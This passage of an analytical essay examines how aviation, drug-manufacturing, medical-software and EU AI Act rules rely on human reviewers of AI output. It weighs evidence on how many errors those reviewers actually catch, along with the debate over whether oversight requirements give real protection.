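Such a test could use seeded errors, which are known errors planted in the documents before review. The organisation would fix the model version, source documents, order of work, time allowed and reviewers' qualifications, then run the workflow on the seeded documents. To show with 95% confidence that the workflow catches at least 90% of one kind of error, reviewers would have to find 29 seeded errors in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If they missed one, they would need to find 45 out of 46. Showing a rate of at least 99% would require finding 299 in a row. Testing the five kinds of error separately would take five times the work, which might be practical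 for a large reactor developer but not for a small software supplier.

A workflow is also harder to keep constant than a tool, because experienced reviewers leave and managers shorten schedules. Under the FAA's approach to tools, a change in the environment where developers use a tool can require new verification even if the tool itself is unchanged. Under the same rule, an organisation that halved the review time in a qualified workflow would have to test the workflow again before relying on the old result. This would make it harder to cut the schedule without anyone noticing the effect on safety.

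Workflow qualification could also do harm if organisations used it to justify dropping other checks. Finding 29 planted errors would not justify ending tests of level A code, because tests can expose errors that reviewers miss. Qualification would be most useful for hazard analyses and other documents that cannot be run, where the alternative is usually to trust the reviewer's signature without measuring how well the reviewer finds errors.

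## Medicines and medical devices: rules that rely on a human reviewer

Aviation's software standard lets developers use an unqualified tool if people verify its output, and it lists what they must confirm. Rules for medicines, medical software and high-risk AI also give legal weight to human review, but they are vaguer about how well the reviewer must do it. A duty to appoint a reviewer is much weaker than a duty to show what share of errors the reviewer catches. Appointing the physicians in Biro's experiment could have satisfied the weaker duty, even though they missed about two-thirds of the errors.

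### Annex 22 and language models in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for making every batch safely and to specification. Much of the evidence of compliance is paperwork, such as batch records, written procedures and reports on deviations from the approved process. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspectorates, proposed a GMP annex on AI. That annex, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, was still a draft in autumn 2026. In notes of a February meeting with industry, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 public comments and expected a final text by the end of the year.

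The draft covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Companies should not use language models in these applications. They may use them in non-critical work, but a person with adequate qualifications and training must always be responsible for ensuring that the output suits its intended use.

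A company therefore has to decide which documents are critical. The record of what went into a batch presumably is, unlike a summary for a training course. A deviation report is harder to classify because it only describes an event, but managers may use it to decide whether to release the batch. The draft does not define "direct". If a company may argue that the impact is indirect because a person checks the report first, almost any drafting becomes non-critical and the ban has little effect.

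The draft bars language models because their output can vary. This is a fairly weak reason. A developer can remove most of the variation by turning off random word choice, and a model that writes the same wrong dose every time is no safer. A better reason comes from the draft's testing rules, which require a company to test a model on data that played no part in its training. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that nobody outside the supplier knows what a language model's training data contained. A company could partly solve this problem by writing new test documents after the supplier has finished training the model.

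Drapeau thinks the ban may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July at which the agency sought advice on allowing generative AI in manufacturing with "guardrails", controls that prevent or catch bad output. The agency asked experts what human oversight would still be necessary and whether it would be enough to ensure accuracy. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

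### Monitoring the person who checks

For the models it allows, the draft comes closer than most rules to requiring companies to measure the human reviewer's performance. If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records, and for the more critical processes it may have to review or test every output.

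Consistent performance isn't necessarily good performance, because a reviewer who misses two-thirds of the errors every month is consistent. A separate clause could expose this. It requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well the old process worked. A company could make the same comparison for the model and its reviewer together. If the old process left a share e₀ of items wrong and the model gets a share e₁ wrong, the reviewer has to catch at least

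d = 1 − e₀ / e₁.

In a hypothetical example, staff used to misclassify 8% of deviations and the model misclassifies 15%. To match the staff's error rate, the reviewer must correct at least 47% of the model's mistakes without introducing new ones. If the reviewer caught only a third of the model's mistakes, as the physicians in Biro's study did, 10% of the classifications would remain wrong, and the company would make fewer errors by leaving the work to its staff.

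None of this clearly binds a company that uses a language model for non-critical drafting. For that use, the draft says only that its principles "may be considered where applicable", so the company's only proof that the review works could be the reviewer's qualifications and training record.

Even a good reviewer who checks documents one at a time can miss an error that appears only across many of them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified deviations by risk. Each classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When the client compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low, although some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a plant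 that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low scores to deviations that lacked words such as "sterile".

This resembles the boric acid in the Idaho draft, since the model applied what was true of one plant to another. But no single report contained anything as conspicuous, so somebody had to compare the reports. A rule that requires people to review and approve every output does not require anyone to make that comparison.

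National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that in April the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI to create product specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA objected to the company's failure to review the documents, not to the use of AI to draft them. It required an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any AI output.

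The letter did not specify how much review is enough. National Law Review suggests that requiring less review for more reliable tools might encourage innovation, though a company would have to know how reliable its tool is to apply such a standard. The FDA expects the review to ensure that the documents are accurate, so a signature on a wrong specification would not satisfy it. But an inspector would have to find the error, and may have no reason to look for one if the document seems sound and has the right signature.

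### Software that a clinician can check

In medical software, the possibility of human review can take a product out of the FDA's hands altogether. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the FDA's clearance before selling it. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart trace.
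2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can meet it even if most doctors never look at the basis for the recommendations. The reviewer also matters under the third criterion, because software that gives recommendations directly to patients is still a device. A clinic's model that sent medical advice straight to patients would fail this criterion. If the same model sends its draft to a physician for approval, it may not count as a device, depending on what it recommends and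 whether it meets the other three criteria.

In September 2022 the FDA published its interpretation of the four criteria in a guidance document, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The guidance argued that automation bias, the tendency to accept software's answer without considering other information, may be more likely when the software offers one answer instead of a list. Software that gave a single diagnosis, a treatment plan or a risk score therefore failed the third criterion. DLA Piper's *Your clinical decision support software may now be regulated by FDA* (2022) described automation bias as a new concept that had not shaped the 2019 draft, and said the guidance could bring many previously unregulated products under FDA oversight.

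The FDA issued a revision, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The revision keeps the statutory criteria, which only Congress can change, but treats several kinds of software more leniently.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation instead of a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
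| Risk scores | Fail criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some, such as long-term heart risk |
| Urgent decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 and linked to single answers | Discussed under criterion 4, without that link |
| Explaining how the software works | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user |

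Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in an FDA presentation on the change, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency still counts against the exemption, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

One of the new examples is a tool that uses a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. A professional should then review, revise and finalise the summary. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this tool, but it would regulate the tool if it analysed the image itself. This boundary makes some sense, because the radiologist has looked at the image before the model writes anything. The arrangement is close to the safer one in nuclear drafting, in which engineers complete the analysis and the model assembles it, though here the model also recommends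 a diagnosis.

### Arguments about the 2026 revision

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. Another argument for it is that, under the 2022 guidance, a developer whose software made one sensible recommendation could help it escape regulation by adding weaker ones to make a list. This would have given clinicians more to read but no better advice. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, add that developers found the old disclosure demands virtually impossible to meet. Shorter explanations may also help the reviewer, since a doctor is more likely to read one page about a program than thirty.

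Gonzalez and Newberger nevertheless question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. They also criticise the agency for making substantial changes without first asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is less critical and doesn't treat the revision as a fundamental deregulatory shift, because many existing policies remain.

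The condition that "only one option is clinically appropriate" seems the weakest part of the new policy, because the software determines whether the clinician sees one option or several. One of the FDA's examples is a program that may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. If such a program wrongly rules out diabetic ketoacidosis in a vomiting child, the doctor sees only a diagnosis of stomach virus. Ketoacidosis is then missing content, and the program gives the doctor no help in the case where help is most needed. A list could omit ketoacidosis too, but it at least shows the doctor that there is a choice to make.

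It is less clear how much the old rule protected patients. The experiments with radiologists and physicians showed that wrong advice misleads them, but none compared a single recommendation with a list. The FDA removed a plausible claim about automation bias from its guidance, but researchers could still test it fairly cheaply.

The FDA asks whether the medical decision is urgent, but neither version addresses whether the clinician is busy. For example, a reply about a blood thinner before next week's tooth extraction is not urgent, but a physician may have only three minutes for it.

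Language models also do not fit the fourth criterion neatly. A program that applies a published guideline can show which rule it used and which of the patient's results triggered it. A physician using a language model can check whether the cited evidence supports the advice, which is useful, but cannot check how the model reached that advice.

The FDA recommends that developers show that review is possible by describing the software's purpose, inputs, methods and data, and the results of validating its algorithm. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but even then the guidance sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must catch.

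### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the overseer more directly. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
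- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover several of the conditions for a meaningful review, but they do not mention time to carry it out, unless that counts as support.

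The EU AI Act names automation bias but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Explaining the bias to students in Skitka's study reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, so awareness may help reviewers catch wrong content but do little to help them notice missing content. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), also object that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on where the system is used. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews in a day.

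Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on camera to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must also identify those people. Requiring separate checks is stricter than the American nuclear rule, which only requires the checker to be someone other than the designer.

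Still, both people are checking a match proposed by the same software. Suppose each would accept 20 of every 100 wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, four get through. At the level that nuclear analysts call high dependence, the second person accepts 60% of the wrong matches that the first accepted, so 12 get through. The logs would show two names in either case. If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can also waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are some of the most likely users.

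No organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in regulated products. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), also from the National Law Review, amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

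### Whether Article 14 covers a model that only drafts

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale. A drafting tool usually meets neither condition, even if people rely on the document it drafts to decide whether a plant is safe.

| What the model drafts | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason |
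|---|---|---|
| A reactor's safety analysis | Probably not | The list covers safety components used in running the electricity supply, and a drafting tool is not part of the plant |
| An aircraft's system safety assessment | Not directly | The Act leaves civil aviation to its own laws, which must take the high-risk requirements into account |
| A drug's batch record | Probably not | Medicine manufacturing is not a listed use |
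| A reply to a patient | Possibly | The software may count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment |

The reactor is the most debatable case. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a wrong leak-rate limit could do that. But the definition refers to a component of a product or of an AI system. The software writes an analysis that describes the reactor and helps engineers operate it safely, but the reactor would run without the software. A court would have to read "component" very broadly to include a word processor that uses a language model.

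Even a tool for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment and poses no significant risk. Developers would have an incentive to describe drafting as preparatory, but a draft can influence the decision by leading the assessor to overlook a hazard.

Under the Act, a program that shuts a valve in a gas network may therefore need trained overseers with the power to stop it, while a model that drafts the analysis of when the valve should shut may need none. Each industry's own law has to fill that gap, as the draft Annex 22 is meant to do for medicines.

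### What each rule accepts as proof

| Rule | What an organisation could show | Could it comply if reviewers missed two-thirds of the errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22, language model in non-critical work | The reviewer's qualifications and training | Probably |
| Draft Annex 22, other AI with reduced testing | Records of reviews and of the reviewer's performance | Possibly, if the old process was no better |
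| US exemption for clinical software | Labelling, validation of the algorithm and sometimes a usability test | Yes |
| Article 14 | Technical documentation, instructions and logs | It depends on what "effectively" means |

Only the rule in the second row comes close to requiring evidence of a detection rate. Article 14 could develop into such a requirement, because a regulator could reasonably ask how a provider knows that people can "effectively" oversee its system. The Act requires the provider to assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and to declare the system's accuracy, but it doesn't expressly require the provider to report how many of the system's errors the overseers catch. A provider could comply with a design review, or it could run an experiment like Biro's. Until regulators or technical standards specify which is required, most providers will presumably choose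 the design review because it is cheaper.

Requiring a detection rate from every user is impractical for a small clinic, which has no one to write faulty practice messages and would learn very little from six of them. The software's supplier could write the messages and pool the results instead. If 50 clinics each tested one physician on the same six messages, the supplier would have 300 results. A detection rate of one third would then have a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 39%, or somewhat wider because each physician's answers are related. The clinics would learn how physicians generally do with that software, but not how their own do.

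### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on algorithms that governments use, for example to assess defendants or benefit claims. He argues that the evidence does not show people can provide the oversight these policies expect, yet the policies make it acceptable to use a flawed algorithm because a person appears to be in control. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

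Green's argument, which was not about safety documents, applies to some of these rules better than to others. It fits the American exemption well, since the clinician's ability to review a recommendation is a reason for the FDA not to examine the software. It also fits the clause in Annex 22 that allows less testing of a model when a person makes the decision. It applies less well to Article 14, which adds human oversight to separate requirements for accuracy and risk management that a provider must meet even when a person oversees the system.

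He proposes requiring the agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that doing so is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. For a drug manufacturer, the first step would mean testing reviewers before relying on their approval.

One argument for human review is that it keeps somebody answerable. For example, the law makes the quality unit responsible for approving documents, so the FDA did not have to show how the AI had gone wrong before citing the company in its warning letter for failing to review them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in these arrangements have several roles besides correcting errors, such as giving reasons for a decision and taking responsibility for it. A reviewer who misses many errors may still perform those roles.

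That reply is stronger for a benefits claim than for a drug specification, because a claimant whose application fails may want a person to explain the decision and hear an appeal, while a patient who takes a contaminated drug gains much less from knowing who signed the record. Accountability protects patients only if it makes the reviewer or the company more careful, and the experiments on this gave mixed results. Holding a reviewer responsible for an error they had no realistic chance of finding is both unfair and ineffective. In that case, responsibility should fall on whoever set the workload and chose the tool.

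Another reply is that the quality of oversight varies and researchers can measure it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose treating oversight as a detection task and applying signal detection theory, which is already used to study how people miss rare targets. Airports already measure something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. On this view, Green's evidence shows that many current arrangements are poor and should be improved.

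Green could accept most of that, since he asks for evidence himself. The remaining dispute is over what an organisation may do before anybody has tested its reviewers. Under Green's approach, it would have to wait. His critics could answer that waiting also does harm, because the old process has errors too and a mediocre reviewer is better than none. That answer is persuasive when the reviewer is an extra safeguard on a system the organisation could use anyway. It fails when the reviewer is the reason the organisation may use the system or test it less, because the law then relies on the reviewer to catch errors that nobody has shown the reviewer can catch.
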